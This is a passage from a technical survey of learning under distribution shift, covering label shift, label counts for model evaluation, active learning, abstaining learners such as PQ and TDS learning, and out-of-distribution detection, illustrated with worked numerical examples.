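Target labels add less when the kind of change is known. Under *label shift*, the proportions of the labels change but the distribution of inputs within each label does not. During an epidemic, for example, more people are ill, but the illness has the same symptoms. Maity, Sun and Banerjee (2020), in *Minimax Optimal Approaches to the Label Shift Problem*, show that a source example is then as useful as a target example for learning what inputs with each label look like. The target sample is essential only for estimating the new proportions.

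Unlabelled target inputs can do this almost as well. The error depends on the larger of two quantities, one for the shape of the classes and the other for their proportions. The second is 1/n_Q, where n_Q is the number of target inputs. With two features, smooth densities and a million source examples, the first is about 0.001, so adding target inputs beyond about 1,000 helps little, whether or not they have labels.

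*Adaptive transfer learning* (Reeve, Cannings and Samworth, 2021) allows the labelling rule itself to change. In one example, medical records list people as at risk of breast cancer only if they have been tested, so the records understate the risk. If people with a higher true risk still have a higher recorded risk, the records rank people correctly, and the learner needs target labels only to find the cut-off. For instance, a recorded risk of 10% might correspond to a true risk of 50%. The cut-off may differ between L regions of the input space, and the learner has to find those regions too.

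Under standard assumptions about smoothness and noise, finding the regions and cut-offs adds an error of about (L/n_Q)^(2/3), where L is the number of regions and n_Q is the number of target labels. Ignoring constants, the error is 0.04 with four regions, 500 target labels and unlimited source data, while learning from the target labels alone would give about 0.36 with ten features. The error is the sum of a source term and a target term, so the learner needs the source sample to learn the order and the target sample to find the cut-offs.

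### Labels for checking a finished model

All the results so far use target labels to choose a rule. Someone who already has a model can use them only to measure its error, and this takes far fewer labels when the class is rich. The earlier figure of 1,060 labels for 99% confidence comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which for a fixed model and n random labelled target examples gives

Pr[ |measured error − true error| > u ] ≤ 2e^(−2nu²)

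Estimating the error rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence means setting u = 0.05 and requiring the right-hand side to be at most 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(40)/(2 × 0.05²), or 738 labels. The usual normal approximation gives about 385 in the worst case, when the true error rate is 50%, and about 140 when it is 10%. If a model is right on all 59 examples in a random target sample, its error rate is at most 5% with 95% confidence.

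The formula does not depend on the model's size or training data, because each test example shows only whether the model was right or wrong. The test is like estimating a coin's bias by tossing it. The calculation also needs no assumption about how source and target are related.

For this measurement to hold, the model must be fixed before anyone looks at the test labels. If a developer uses the same labels to pick the best of 1,000 models, the measurement has to be accurate for all 1,000 at once, which takes about 2,120 labels by the same bound. Training amounts to picking from the whole class, and measuring the error of every rule in a class to within u takes on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/u² labels, as Dwork and colleagues note. That is about 41,000 for d = 100 and u = 0.05. A model's error on its own training labels can therefore be misleading, because a model that memorises 738 labelled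 records makes no mistakes on them, whatever its error on the next patient.

The test examples must also be a random sample from the target distribution. If doctors label only the cases they find easy, the 738 labels measure the model's error only on those cases.

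## Choosing which target inputs to label

Measuring a finished model requires a random sample of target labels, but labelling at random is an inefficient way to find a good rule. As a learner eliminates candidate rules, the remaining ones agree on more and more of the target, and labelling an input on which they all agree eliminates none of them. In *active learning*, the learner chooses which inputs to have labelled. *Activized Learning* (Hanneke, 2011) describes the most common form, in which the learner has a large pool of unlabelled inputs, here from the target. It picks one, receives its label, and uses that label to pick the next. Its efficiency is measured only by the number of labels it requests.

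In the running example, t lies somewhere between 1 and 2, and target inputs are uniform on that interval. The learner first asks about an input at 1.5. If the label is 1, t is at least 1.5, and otherwise it is lower. The learner then asks about the middle of the remaining range, and so on. Each answer halves the range, so after q queries a guess in the middle has a target error of at most 1/2^(q+1). Six queries bring this to 1/128, which is below 0.01 wherever t lies. (If the pool has no input exactly in the middle, the nearest one will do.)

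With labels for n randomly chosen inputs, the learner estimates t as the midpoint between the closest labelled inputs on either side of it. The error then exceeds ε with probability of about e^(−2nε), so the number of labels needed grows as 1/ε.

| Target error at most | Queries | Random labels, for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 | 230 |
| 0.001 | 9 | 2,300 |
| 0.0001 | 13 | 23,000 |

Sometimes one query is enough. In the example of the alternating points, the target labels are either all 1 or all 0, so the label of any target point determines the rest. A random label would work just as well here, because the two labellings differ everywhere. If they differed on only 1% of the target, a learner would need about 460 random labels for a 99% chance of seeing one that distinguishes them, but it would still need only one query if it chose the point itself.

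This works only because the learner knows there are just two candidates. If 1,000 target points could have any pattern of labels, each answer would reveal the label of a single point. A learner that guessed the remaining labels by coin toss would need 900 queries to reduce its expected error to 5%.

### Asking only where the remaining rules disagree

Halving relies on thresholds being ordered. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner published a method in 1994 that works for any class in the realisable case. Hanneke calls it CAL, after their initials.

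1. Keep every rule in the class that fits all the labels seen so far.
2. Take the next unlabelled target input.
3. If all the remaining rules give it the same label, accept that label without asking.
4. If two of them disagree, ask for the label and discard every rule that gets it wrong.
5. Continue until the inputs or the budget run out, then output any remaining rule.

The method never discards the true rule, so every label it accepts in step 3 is correct. In the running example with t = 1.5, a learner that works through 230 target inputs queries the labels of about 11 on average and infers the rest. This gives it the same information as labels for 230 random inputs would. It makes more than six queries because it takes the inputs in the order they arrive instead of looking for the middle one.

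The standard analysis uses the *disagreement coefficient*, θ. Let D(r) be the fraction of target inputs on which at least two rules disagree, counting only rules that differ from the true one on at most a fraction r of the target. θ is the largest value of D(r)/r over all r above ε. For thresholds, θ is 2, because those within r of the true one disagree only on a stretch of length 2r. When θ stays bounded as ε shrinks, the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

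*Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (2025) uses the same coefficient for a learner that can query inputs from each of k distributions and has to do nearly as well as the best single rule on all of them. About (d + k) · θ · ln(1/ε) queries are enough when ε is not too small, where θ is the largest of the k coefficients. The guarantee covers the target only if the target is one of the k distributions. For d = 100 and fifty hospitals, d + k is 150, whereas the hardest classes needed labels in proportion to k times d, or 5,000, when the target was a fifty-first hospital that supplied no data.

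### Starting from source labels

A learner with source data can discard rules before its first query. Suppose the source in the running example extended to 1.9, with every label still 1. Only thresholds between 1.9 and 2 would remain, and the learner would need three queries instead of six to bring the error below 0.01.

This is safe only if the true target rule also fits the source. Suppose the alternating points from earlier are 1,000 source points labelled 0 and 1,000 target points labelled 1, and the learner searches among thresholds. The source labels eliminate every threshold except those to the left of the first source point. These disagree only on the leftmost target point, so the learner queries that point and receives a 1. The method allows no more queries, because the remaining thresholds agree on the other 999 target points, and the learner gets all of those wrong.

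*Active Learning with Logged Data* (Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi, 2018) analyses a case where the old labels are reliable but unevenly spread. For example, doctors may give a treatment to only some patients, so the records show its effect only for those patients. The learning algorithm is given the probability that the doctors treated each kind of patient, and has to produce a rule for the whole population. It can also query the outcomes of new patients.

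Their algorithm first keeps only the rules that do well on the records, allowing for chance errors. It then estimates each rule's error from the old and new labels together, giving more weight to kinds of patient that are rarely labelled in either. Weighting the records alone would make the estimates erratic, since a patient of a kind that doctors treated 1% of the time would count 100 times. Finally, the algorithm doesn't request labels for kinds of patient that the records already cover well.

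Among the kinds of patients on which the remaining rules disagree, the benefit depends on the kind that doctors treated at the lowest rate. If doctors treated at least 5% of each such kind, 10,000 records replace about 500 of the new patients the learner would otherwise have to examine, ignoring constants. If doctors never treated one of these kinds, the records replace none. *The Label Complexity of Active Learning from Observational Data* (2019) refines the method by capping the largest weights.

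### Classes for which queries save little

Suppose that target inputs are uniform on [1,2] and that the label is 0 everywhere except possibly on one interval of length 0.01. The interval could be in any of 100 non-overlapping places. As long as the answers are 0, each query rules out only one place, so the learner may need about 100 queries, which is again of order 1/ε. Once it finds a 1, it can locate the two ends of the interval by binary search.

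Linear separators have the same difficulty when one label is rare. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) assumes normally distributed inputs and lets the learner request a label for any point, though some labels may be wrong. If the rarer label has probability p, the learner still needs on the order of 1/p or 1/ε queries, whichever is smaller, before the efficient part of the search begins.

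*Active Learning with Simple Questions* (2024) says that choosing which examples to label reduces the number of labels needed exponentially only in very idealised settings. Its counterexample is classifying points in the plane with a straight line. If 1,000 points lie on a circle, a line can separate any one of them from the rest, so a learner that has received 999 answers of 0 still can't infer the last label. The paper proposes asking a different kind of question, such as whether every example in a region has label 0. For decision trees, *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) proves that without extra assumptions the disagreement coefficient is not usefully bounded and the label count is polynomial.

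These counts include the labels needed to confirm that the learner has succeeded. If there is no interval, a learner that starts with "always 0" is already right, and the 100 queries only confirm it. Hanneke proves that if we count only the labels needed to find a good rule, active learning eventually needs fewer labels than random sampling for every class of finite VC dimension with noise-free labels, on all but trivial problems. If the algorithm must also confirm that it has reached the required accuracy, then on some problems no method of choosing queries needs fewer labels than random sampling. A hospital about to use a diagnostic tool would want the count that includes the labels needed for confirmation.

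Restricting a learner to a pool of sampled inputs can also increase the number of labels it needs. Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, compares learners that can request labels only for sampled inputs with learners that can make up their own inputs. For linear separators through the origin, whose labels depend only on an input's direction, the two need about the same number of labels under two conditions: every hyperplane through the origin has probability zero, and every range of directions, or its mirror image, contains some inputs. If either condition fails, the learner with a pool can need order 1/ε labels, even if the pool is unlimited, while the other needs order log(1/ε). When both hold, the learner with a pool still needs enough unlabelled inputs, and no single pool size is enough for every such distribution.

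Sharma's theorem also covers a kind of distribution shift. The learner can ask for labels on inputs from one distribution and be judged on another, provided that the first contains inputs in every direction or its opposite and the second puts no probability on a hyperplane. The labelled inputs can be quite unlike the target inputs because the rule is assumed to be linear. Labels in one region therefore give information about labels in another, as they did in the extrapolation results that assumed a straight line. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) instead combines queries on source inputs with the option to abstain.

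### Noisy labels

*Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention* (Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy, 2021) gives a simple example where choosing which inputs to label doesn't help. There is only one possible input, and its label is 1 with probability either 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε. The learner therefore needs on the order of 1/ε² labels to tell which probability is correct, just as it would if the inputs were chosen at random.

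They attribute this observation to Kääriäinen, who also showed in 2006 that just as many labels can be needed without noise, if no rule in the class is right. Suppose the class contains only "always 0" and "always 1", and the true labels are a fixed but irregular mixture, with slightly more of one than the other. Finding the better rule then means estimating which label is more common, as in an opinion poll, and choosing the inputs cleverly doesn't help.

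Queries keep most of their advantage under milder noise, where the best possible rule is in the class and each label is wrong independently with a probability clearly below one half. In the running example with 10% of labels wrong, the learner could request labels for nine neighbouring inputs at each step and follow the majority, which is wrong about 0.1% of the time when all nine lie on the same side of t. The search then takes 54 labels instead of six.

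How much queries save in general was open for about twenty years. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) proves that the leading term in the number of labels needed is always smaller with queries than with labels on randomly chosen inputs, by a factor proportional to the error of the best rule in the class. If that rule errs on 2% of the target, the leading term falls about fiftyfold, ignoring constants. In the example with a single input, the best rule errs almost half the time, so the guaranteed saving is small, which is consistent with the lower bound.

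### Asking where the source is thin

All of these methods except Yan and colleagues' come from ordinary active learning, which aims to reduce the number of labels needed. Under distribution shift, queries can also fill gaps in the source data. Berlind and Urner (2015) gave the first formal analysis of this use in *Active Nearest Neighbors in Changing Environments*. They assume covariate shift but no particular hypothesis class.

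ANDA takes labelled source examples, a pool of unlabelled target inputs, and two settings, k and a larger number k′. For each target input, it finds the k′ nearest examples in the two samples combined. If fewer than k of them come from the source, it queries the target input's label. ANDA then labels any new input by a majority vote among its k nearest labelled examples, whether from the source or from queries.

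The guarantee relies on every new input x having at least k labelled examples within 3r, where r is the distance from x to its k′-th nearest input in the target pool. If at least k of those k′ pool inputs have labels, they are already within r of x. Otherwise at least one of them, z, has no label, which means that ANDA found k source examples among the k′ nearest neighbours of z. These neighbours lie within 2r of z, and z lies within r of x, so the k source examples lie within 3r of x.

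So wherever the target pool is dense, there are labelled examples nearby. Berlind and Urner's bound on expected target error therefore depends on the size of the pool, how smoothly the label probabilities vary, and how many small regions are needed to cover the target, but not on how the source relates to the target. The number of queries does depend on the source. If the source sample is larger than the target pool by a factor of about 1/w, ignoring constants and logarithms, ANDA very probably makes no queries in regions where the ratio of source to target probability exceeds w. In a simulation where the source covered about half the target, almost all the queries fell in the other half.

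In the running example, the source covers none of the target. The basic version of ANDA would query almost the whole pool, and a version that also applies each queried label to neighbouring inputs would still query a fixed fraction of it. A halving search needs six labels because it relies on the rule being a threshold. ANDA reduces the number of labels needed by relying on the source, and it cannot infer labels in a region that neither the source nor its queries have reached. It may also query corrupted or highly unusual records, because they have few source neighbours. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) warns of this risk in methods that seek out diverse inputs.

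Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, work out how much target labels are worth in this setting. They measure how thinly the source covers the target with an exponent, γ. It is the smallest number for which, up to a constant, every ball of radius r around a typical target input satisfies

source probability ≥ r^γ · target probability

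If the pointwise weight ratio stays above some positive number, γ is 0. If the source misses part of the target, γ is infinite. As an intermediate example, suppose target inputs are uniform on [−1,1] and the source density is proportional to x², so it falls to zero at x = 0. Then γ is 2, and the interval within 0.1 of zero has probability 0.1 under the target but 0.001 under the source. Unlike the transfer exponent ρ, γ depends only on the inputs, not on the hypothesis class.

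With smooth label probabilities and target inputs that fill D dimensions fairly evenly, n_P source labels are as useful as about n_P^((2+D)/(2+D+γ)) target labels. The best achievable error then depends on the sum of this number and n_Q, the number of target labels the learner has. This rate is optimal even for learners that know both input distributions exactly, so unlabelled inputs cannot improve it, but they can show where labels are missing.

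Kpotufe and Martinet extend ANDA to use this. Their version considers a series of values of k, each double the last, and queries a target input if, for any of them, fewer than k of its 2k nearest neighbours are already due to have labels. For each prediction, it picks a suitable k from the series. Without knowing γ, it achieves nearly the same error as a learner with labels for the entire target pool. If the source sample is large enough relative to the pool, it very probably queries no labels. The table shows both thresholds for a million source labels and D = 2, ignoring constants.

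| γ | Target labels that the source is worth | Largest pool for which the procedure asks nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 100 |
| infinite | 1 | 1 |

For γ = 2 and a pool of 5,000 inputs, the procedure may therefore select inputs whose labels reduce the error very little. Kpotufe and Martinet leave open whether a learner that isn't given the smoothness and noise of the problem could do better.

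Both procedures rely on source labels wherever the source is dense, which the covariate shift assumption justifies. If the labelling rule has changed there, neither procedure will detect it, because neither requests labels for patients who resemble those in the source. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (2026) allows one such change, where a hidden variable that affects the labels has a different distribution in the target. It proves that the data determine the right predictor if the domains satisfy a rank condition, then uses a limited budget to collect target labels and measurements related to the hidden variable.

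### What a query depends on

A learner needs target inputs it can have labelled, or at least inputs whose labels give information about the target. *Transductive Active Learning* (Hübotter, Treven and colleagues, 2024) studies learners that can sample only from an accessible region but have to predict outside it. The paper proves that, under general regularity conditions, choosing samples to reduce uncertainty about the prediction targets reduces it to the smallest level the accessible data allow. That level may still be high. In the running example, a learner restricted to inputs between 0 and 1 could request any number of labels and learn nothing about t.

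The answers also have to be right. Suppose t is 1.9 and the labeller makes one mistake, answering 0 to the first query at 1.5. The learner then searches between 1 and 1.5, receives five correct answers of 1, and settles on a threshold of about 1.49. Its error is 41%, even though the six answers are consistent with one another. If 230 randomly chosen inputs were labelled instead, a single mistake would contradict the labels of nearby inputs. Mistakes may also be more common in active learning, because the learner asks mostly about inputs near the boundary between the labels, where doctors are likely to be least sure.

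The queried labels also can't serve as a test set, because they are not a random sample of the target. The halving search guarantees its own accuracy if the labels follow a threshold. When that is uncertain, testing requires separate labels for randomly chosen target inputs. Even the earlier test, which requires no mistakes on 59 labels, uses about ten times as many labels as the search.

Finally, the answers go out of date if the labelling rule changes. Six queries locate t to within 0.008, but if t can move by 0.001 a day, it could be a further 0.1 away after 100 days. If the rule keeps changing, the learner has to keep querying for as long as it is in use. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) studies rules that can change a little at every step, and bounds both the error at a given time and the number of queries sufficient to achieve it.

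## Guarantees for learners that may abstain

A learner with no target labels and nobody to query can still decline to answer. The impossibility proofs assume that the learner must answer, which makes it wrong under one of two labellings that fit the same data. In the running example, a learner that answers 1 for inputs up to 1 and abstains on larger inputs never makes a mistake, whatever t is.

Classifiers that can abstain date from the 1950s, but most work on them assumed an unchanged distribution and used abstention for ambiguous inputs. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gave the first guarantee that covers every class of finite VC dimension and any pair of source and target distributions. One of its examples is a system trained on lung scans from before 2019 to detect abnormal ones, then used on patients with COVID-19.

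### Few errors on the target, few refusals on the source

In their model, *PQ learning*, the learner receives n labelled source examples and n unlabelled target inputs. One rule in H labels both distributions correctly, but P and Q can otherwise be anything. The learner outputs a prediction rule and a set of inputs on which it will use that rule. With probability at least 1 − δ, it has to achieve

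Q(the learner answers and is wrong) + P(the learner refuses) ≤ ε

The second term measures refusals on the source, even though users care about refusals on the target, because no learner can keep target refusals low in every case. If a learner refused 5% of the target in the running example, its error rates for t = 1 and t = 2 would add to 95%, so one of them would be at least 47.5%. Limiting refusals on the source prevents the learner from refusing everything but still lets it refuse inputs that the source never produces.

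Refusals on the target then depend on the size of the shift:

target refusals ≤ source refusals + total variation distance between P and Q

This holds because the total variation distance is the largest difference between any event's probabilities under P and Q, and a refusal is an event. In the running example the distance is 1, so the learner could refuse the whole target and still satisfy the bound. For the two hospitals where 2% and 20% of patients are over 80, the distance is 0.18, so a learner that refuses 1% of source patients refuses at most 19% of target patients.

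Goldwasser and colleagues also bound the learner's refusals of inputs that are at most Λ times as probable in the target as in the source. As a share of all target inputs, these refusals are at most Λ times the learner's refusal rate on the source. At the two hospitals, Λ is 10 for every patient, which lowers the limit from 19% to 10%.

### Deciding what to refuse

Suppose the correct label is 1 inside some unknown interval on a line and 0 outside it. If the source sample contains some 1s, each end of the interval lies between an outermost 1 and the nearest 0 beyond it. The learner can abstain on points in those two gaps and label every other point correctly.

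The harder case is a sample of 10,000 source examples that all have label 0. The interval may then lie inside any gap between neighbouring examples, and the target may lie entirely inside the same gap. A learner with no information about the target would have to abstain on every gap to be safe, so it would also abstain on almost every future source input.

With 10,000 unlabelled target inputs, the learner can refuse only the gaps that contain more than 100 of them and answer 0 elsewhere. It then makes at most 100 errors on the target sample, or 1%. At most 99 gaps can contain that many inputs. Together, these gaps hold about 1% of the source if they are of typical size and about 6% if they are the largest. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, note that the PQ guarantee provably needs both the unlabelled target inputs and the option to refuse.

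Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to any class:

1. Find a rule h in H that fits all the source labels.
2. Among the other rules that fit them, find the rule c that disagrees with h on the most target inputs not yet refused.
3. If these disagreements make up more than a fraction ε of the target sample, refuse every input on which c and h disagree, then return to step 2.
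4. Otherwise stop, and use h on every input that remains.

The true rule fits the source labels, so it is always a candidate for c. When the algorithm stops, no candidate disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the target sample within the region where the learner still answers, so h is wrong on at most that fraction. In the running example, if h has its threshold at 1.5, a rule with its threshold near 1 removes the inputs from 1 to 1.5, and one with its threshold near 2 removes the rest. The learner then abstains on nearly all of the target and almost none of the source.

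Each round refuses more than a fraction ε of the target sample, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The algorithm never refuses inputs in its source sample, because c and h agree on all of them. Since a small number of rules from H define the refused region, that region is unlikely to contain many new source inputs. The refusal rate on the source is at most of order d/(εn), up to logarithmic factors. A smaller ε means fewer errors but more refusals, and the bounds on the two are equal when ε is about √(d/n).

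With d = 10, a million source examples and a million target inputs, the theorem guarantees with 95% confidence that the learner refuses at most 3.4% of the source and is wrong on at most 6.8% of the target. Halving the error takes about four times as many examples, compared with twice as many in ordinary learning, which has the faster rate d/n.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for every VC dimension, this slower rate is unavoidable for some class, even with unlimited target inputs. Suppose, for example, that 100 rare inputs each have a source probability of 1/10,000, the target is uniform on these 100 inputs, and every input has label 0 except possibly one of the rare ones. A sample of n = 10,000 source examples misses about 37 of the rare inputs. If the learner answers on all 37, it may be wrong on 1% of the target. If it refuses them all, it refuses 0.37% of the source. Both figures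 are of order 1/√n (1%), far above 1/n (0.01%).

Noise weakens the guarantee. If the learner knows only that some rule in H has an error of at most η on both source and target, it cannot guarantee that its target errors and source refusals will both stay below √(η/8), which is 5% when η is 2%. Rejectron comes close to the best possible guarantee, but because of the square root, even modest noise makes that guarantee much weaker. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a bound that multiplies source errors by a factor R above 1. If R is 5, and the learned rule and the best available rule each have errors of 1%, the bound on target errors is about 11%.

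### A test with handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tried a simplified version of their method on images of handwritten letters. They trained classifiers on 7,000 lower-case examples of each of eight letters, then built two target sets of 48,000 images each. Half of each set was ordinary lower-case letters. The other half of the first set was upper-case versions of the same letters. The other half of the second set came from an attacker who had found one misclassified image of each letter and submitted 3,000 copies of it, each with a tiny change to a single pixel.

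They compared their method with SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns from source data alone which inputs to refuse. On the set with upper-case letters, SelectiveNet refused 46% of the images and had an error rate of 0.8%. On the set with repeated mistakes, it refused 24% and had an error rate of 77%. Each copied image looks like an ordinary letter, so the problem can be detected only from the target sample as a whole.

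The simplified method trains a second model to distinguish source images from target images, then refuses any image that this model confidently assigns to the target. With a suitable cut-off, it had a low refusal rate on the source and a low error rate on each target set. A user without target labels could measure the refusal rate at each cut-off but not the error rate. The theorem also doesn't cover this one-round version.

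### Accepting or rejecting the whole target

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, study a learner that makes one decision about the entire target sample. In *TDS learning*, the learner either rejects the sample or accepts it and outputs a prediction rule. In the realisable case, it has to meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

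- **Soundness:** if the learner accepts, its rule has a target error of at most ε.
- **Completeness:** if source and target inputs have the same distribution, the learner accepts.

Soundness must hold for every target distribution, provided that a single rule in H labels both source and target correctly. Without completeness, a learner could satisfy soundness by rejecting every sample.

A TDS learner doesn't have to detect every shift. Suppose source inputs are uniform on [0,2] and the true threshold is 1.3. A thousand source examples narrow the threshold to an interval about 0.004 wide. The learner can accept any target sample with few inputs in this interval, so it can accept a target that is uniform on [1,2], even though its total variation distance from the source is 0.5. In the running example, the learner rejects the target because all of it lies where thresholds consistent with the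 source examples disagree.

When no rule in H is perfect on both source and target, the guarantee must again include the joint error λ. Suppose H contains the opposite of each of its rules, the source labels follow a rule f in H, and the target inputs have the same distribution as the source inputs. If the target labels also follow f, λ = 0, and if they are all reversed, λ = 1. The learner's data are the same in both cases. Its test can only check inputs, so it cannot detect the reversal, and completeness requires the learner to accept. A rule that is nearly always right in the first case is then nearly always wrong in the second. Klivans and colleagues conclude that every guarantee must allow an error that grows in proportion to λ.

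The usual agnostic guarantee allows a target error of λ plus the smallest source error in H, plus ε. If source and target are identical and the best rule has an error of 5%, then λ is 10% and the guarantee allows 15% plus ε. Stavropoulos removes the source-error term by requiring that, for every rule f in H, the learner's rule disagree with f on the target at most ε more often than f errs on the source. Source labels and unlabelled target inputs are enough to check this. Applying the requirement to the rule whose source and target errors add up to λ, as in the proof of the additive bound, gives a target error of at most λ + ε, or 10% plus ε in the example.

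### Enough data, too much computation

The earlier impossibility proofs were *statistical*, meaning that the data did not contain the answer and more computing power would not have helped. Abstention removes that obstacle for every class of finite VC dimension, but a *computational* obstacle can remain when the data are sufficient but no known algorithm can use them in a reasonable time.

Rejectron's second step takes the most computation. The algorithm can do it by building an artificial training set and looking for the rule in H that makes the fewest errors on it. In this set, source examples keep their labels and are counted many times, while each remaining target input gets the opposite of the label that h gives it. Because there may be no rule that fits the set perfectly, this search is as hard as learning from arbitrarily noisy labels. That is believed to be intractable even for *halfspaces*,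 the rules that separate two labels by a straight line, a plane or its equivalent in more dimensions.

Kalai and Kanade found that PQ learning requires somewhat less. It is equivalent to learning with one-sided noise, where the learner must make almost no mistakes of one kind and as few as possible of the other. Their algorithm first splits the inputs by predicted label, then trains classifiers within each part to find inputs that almost certainly come from the target distribution.

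Splitting the points by the label h gives them matters when, for example, the source consists of two opposite points on a circle, the target adds another opposite pair, and the rules are lines through the centre. The learner should refuse only the new pair, but no line through the centre separates one pair from the other. The points that h labels 1 include only one from each pair, and a line through the centre can separate those two.

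*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* proves that any efficient TDS learner that works for all distributions can be turned into an efficient PQ learner, even though PQ learning seems to need more precision because the learner has to decide about each input. The converse is simple, since a PQ learner becomes a TDS learner if it rejects the whole sample whenever it would refuse too many target inputs.

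If the TDS learner accepts, its rule can answer on every input. If it tends to reject, its decision helps identify which distribution the inputs came from. Suppose it examines samples of 1,000 inputs and accepts 99% of those from the source but at most 98% of those from the target. As target inputs replace source inputs one at a time, the acceptance rate falls by at least one percentage point over the 1,000 replacements, so at least one replacement lowers it by 0.001 percentage points or more. That replacement gives a very weak test of whether a single input comes from the source or the target.

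The proof uses such tests to divide the inputs into regions, and repeats the process within each region. Eventually, apart from a small remainder, every region is one of three kinds. In the first, the TDS learner accepts, so its rule is accurate there. In the second, nearly all the inputs come from the target, so refusing them causes few refusals on the source. In the third, nearly all the inputs come from the source, so even wrong answers cause few errors on the target.

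The equivalence implies that, for arbitrary distributions, TDS learning of halfspaces is as hard as PQ learning, and so at least as hard as learning an intersection of many halfspaces from ordinary data. As of May 2026, nobody had a polynomial-time algorithm for learning an intersection of even two. The table separates the two kinds of obstacle, with D as the number of input coordinates.

| Problem | Data | Computation |
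|---|---|---|
| Running example, learner must answer | No amount is enough | Irrelevant |
| TDS learning of monotone rules, uniform source | At least 2^(0.04D) examples for large D | At least as long |
| PQ or TDS learning of halfspaces, any distributions | Polynomial in D and 1/ε | Probably not polynomial |
| The same, normally distributed source | D^O(log 1/ε) is enough | D^O(log 1/ε) |
| The same, any distributions, with queries before target data arrive | Polynomial | Polynomial |

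A rule is monotone if changing a feature from no to yes never changes the label from 1 to 0. With 1,000 features, the formula gives about 10^12 examples. The VC dimension of the class of monotone rules grows exponentially with the number of features, D, so the general guarantee for PQ learning does not help here.

For a normally distributed source, the fourth row covers only the realisable case. Klivans and colleagues' algorithm relies partly on comparing the source and target averages of coordinates and of products of a few coordinates. When the averages match closely enough, certain errors measured on the source carry over to the target. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) obtains PQ learners with similar running times by repeatedly removing regions where nearly all inputs are outliers. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution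 Shift* (2025) extends efficient TDS learning to some networks with one hidden layer.

The last row assumes a learner that can query the label of any input before it sees the target. In the simplest case, where the boundary passes through the origin, the learner queries randomly chosen points, reverses each point with a negative label, and averages the results. This average is a vector roughly perpendicular to the boundary, so the learner can safely answer on inputs far from it on either side. If too many source inputs lie close to the boundary, the learner first changes the coordinates to move a reasonable share of them away from it. It then repeats the process on the inputs it still can't answer. With ten coordinates, about 150 rounds are enough to leave at most 2.5% of the source sample unanswered.

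Here the queries reduce computing time, whereas active learning mainly uses them to reduce the number of labels needed. But they can fall anywhere in the input space, including on combinations of measurements that no patient could have, and a doctor might be unable to answer these. Earlier work proved that a closely related task takes exponentially many queries if they must stay within a bounded region.

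### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Many practical systems use *out-of-distribution detection* to decide which inputs to refuse. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) notes that such methods often score each input and refuse it when the score is on the wrong side of a cut-off. The detector usually learns only from source inputs but must recognise inputs from any other distribution.

Fang and five co-authors formalised this problem in 2022 and proved that learning an out-of-distribution detector can be impossible even under fairly strict assumptions. No detector can be perfect if the same input can come from both distributions. Garov and Chaudhuri show in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) that ruling out such overlap does not guarantee that a detector can be learned.

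Suppose source inputs are uniform on [0,1] but never equal some unknown number x, and novel inputs always equal x. No finite sample reveals x. A detector that flags a fraction m of the interval raises false alarms on a fraction m of source inputs. Averaged over the possible values of x, it catches novel inputs with probability m, so it does no better than flagging inputs at random. The class of rules "accept everything except one number" has VC dimension 1, so this example disproves the 2022 paper's conjecture that a finite VC dimension would suffice whenever the class contains a perfect detector.

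Detection becomes possible under stronger assumptions. If novel inputs are always more than a known distance τ from every possible source input, the detector can accept everything within τ of a source example and flag the rest. This detector never accepts a novel input, and its false alarms become rarer as the sample grows. Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish learners that can fix a sufficient sample size in advance from those whose sample size must depend on the unknown source.

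| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Learnable if the sample size may depend on the source | Learnable with a sample size fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Novel inputs at least τ away | Yes | If the source region has a known maximum width |
| Source or novel inputs have a smooth density | Yes | If the source region has a known maximum width |
| Source region is convex, in two or more dimensions | No | No |
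| The same, and source inputs have a density | Yes | No |

In the fourth row, the natural detector accepts every input inside the smallest convex shape that contains the source examples. If 99% of source inputs lie exactly on the edge of a disc, this shape is a polygon that touches the edge only at its corners, so the detector rejects almost all the inputs on that edge.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors work reasonably well in practice because real data and benchmarks often have some of these helpful properties. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, likewise argue that the conditions behind some impossibility theorems may not hold in practical cases. A detector that adapts to new data still needs assumptions. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) constructs two situations that produce the same unlabelled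 data but require different cut-offs, so no method can choose the right cut-off in both without labels.

A PQ learner avoids these results partly because it has access to target inputs, and partly because its task is easier. It only has to recognise enough of the novel inputs that it might label wrongly, rather than every novel input. If the source data cover [0,2] and place the threshold near 1.3, an input of 5 is novel, but every threshold consistent with the source data labels it 0. A PQ learner can therefore label this input correctly, even though a detector should flag it.

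### When the learner refuses most of the target

A learner that abstains on most of the target has arguably not generalised to it. In the running example, the learner satisfies the PQ guarantee while correctly labelling no more than a small fraction of the target. It answers only where the source labels and the hypothesis class already determine the label, apart from a small allowance for error, and abstaining adds no information about the rest.

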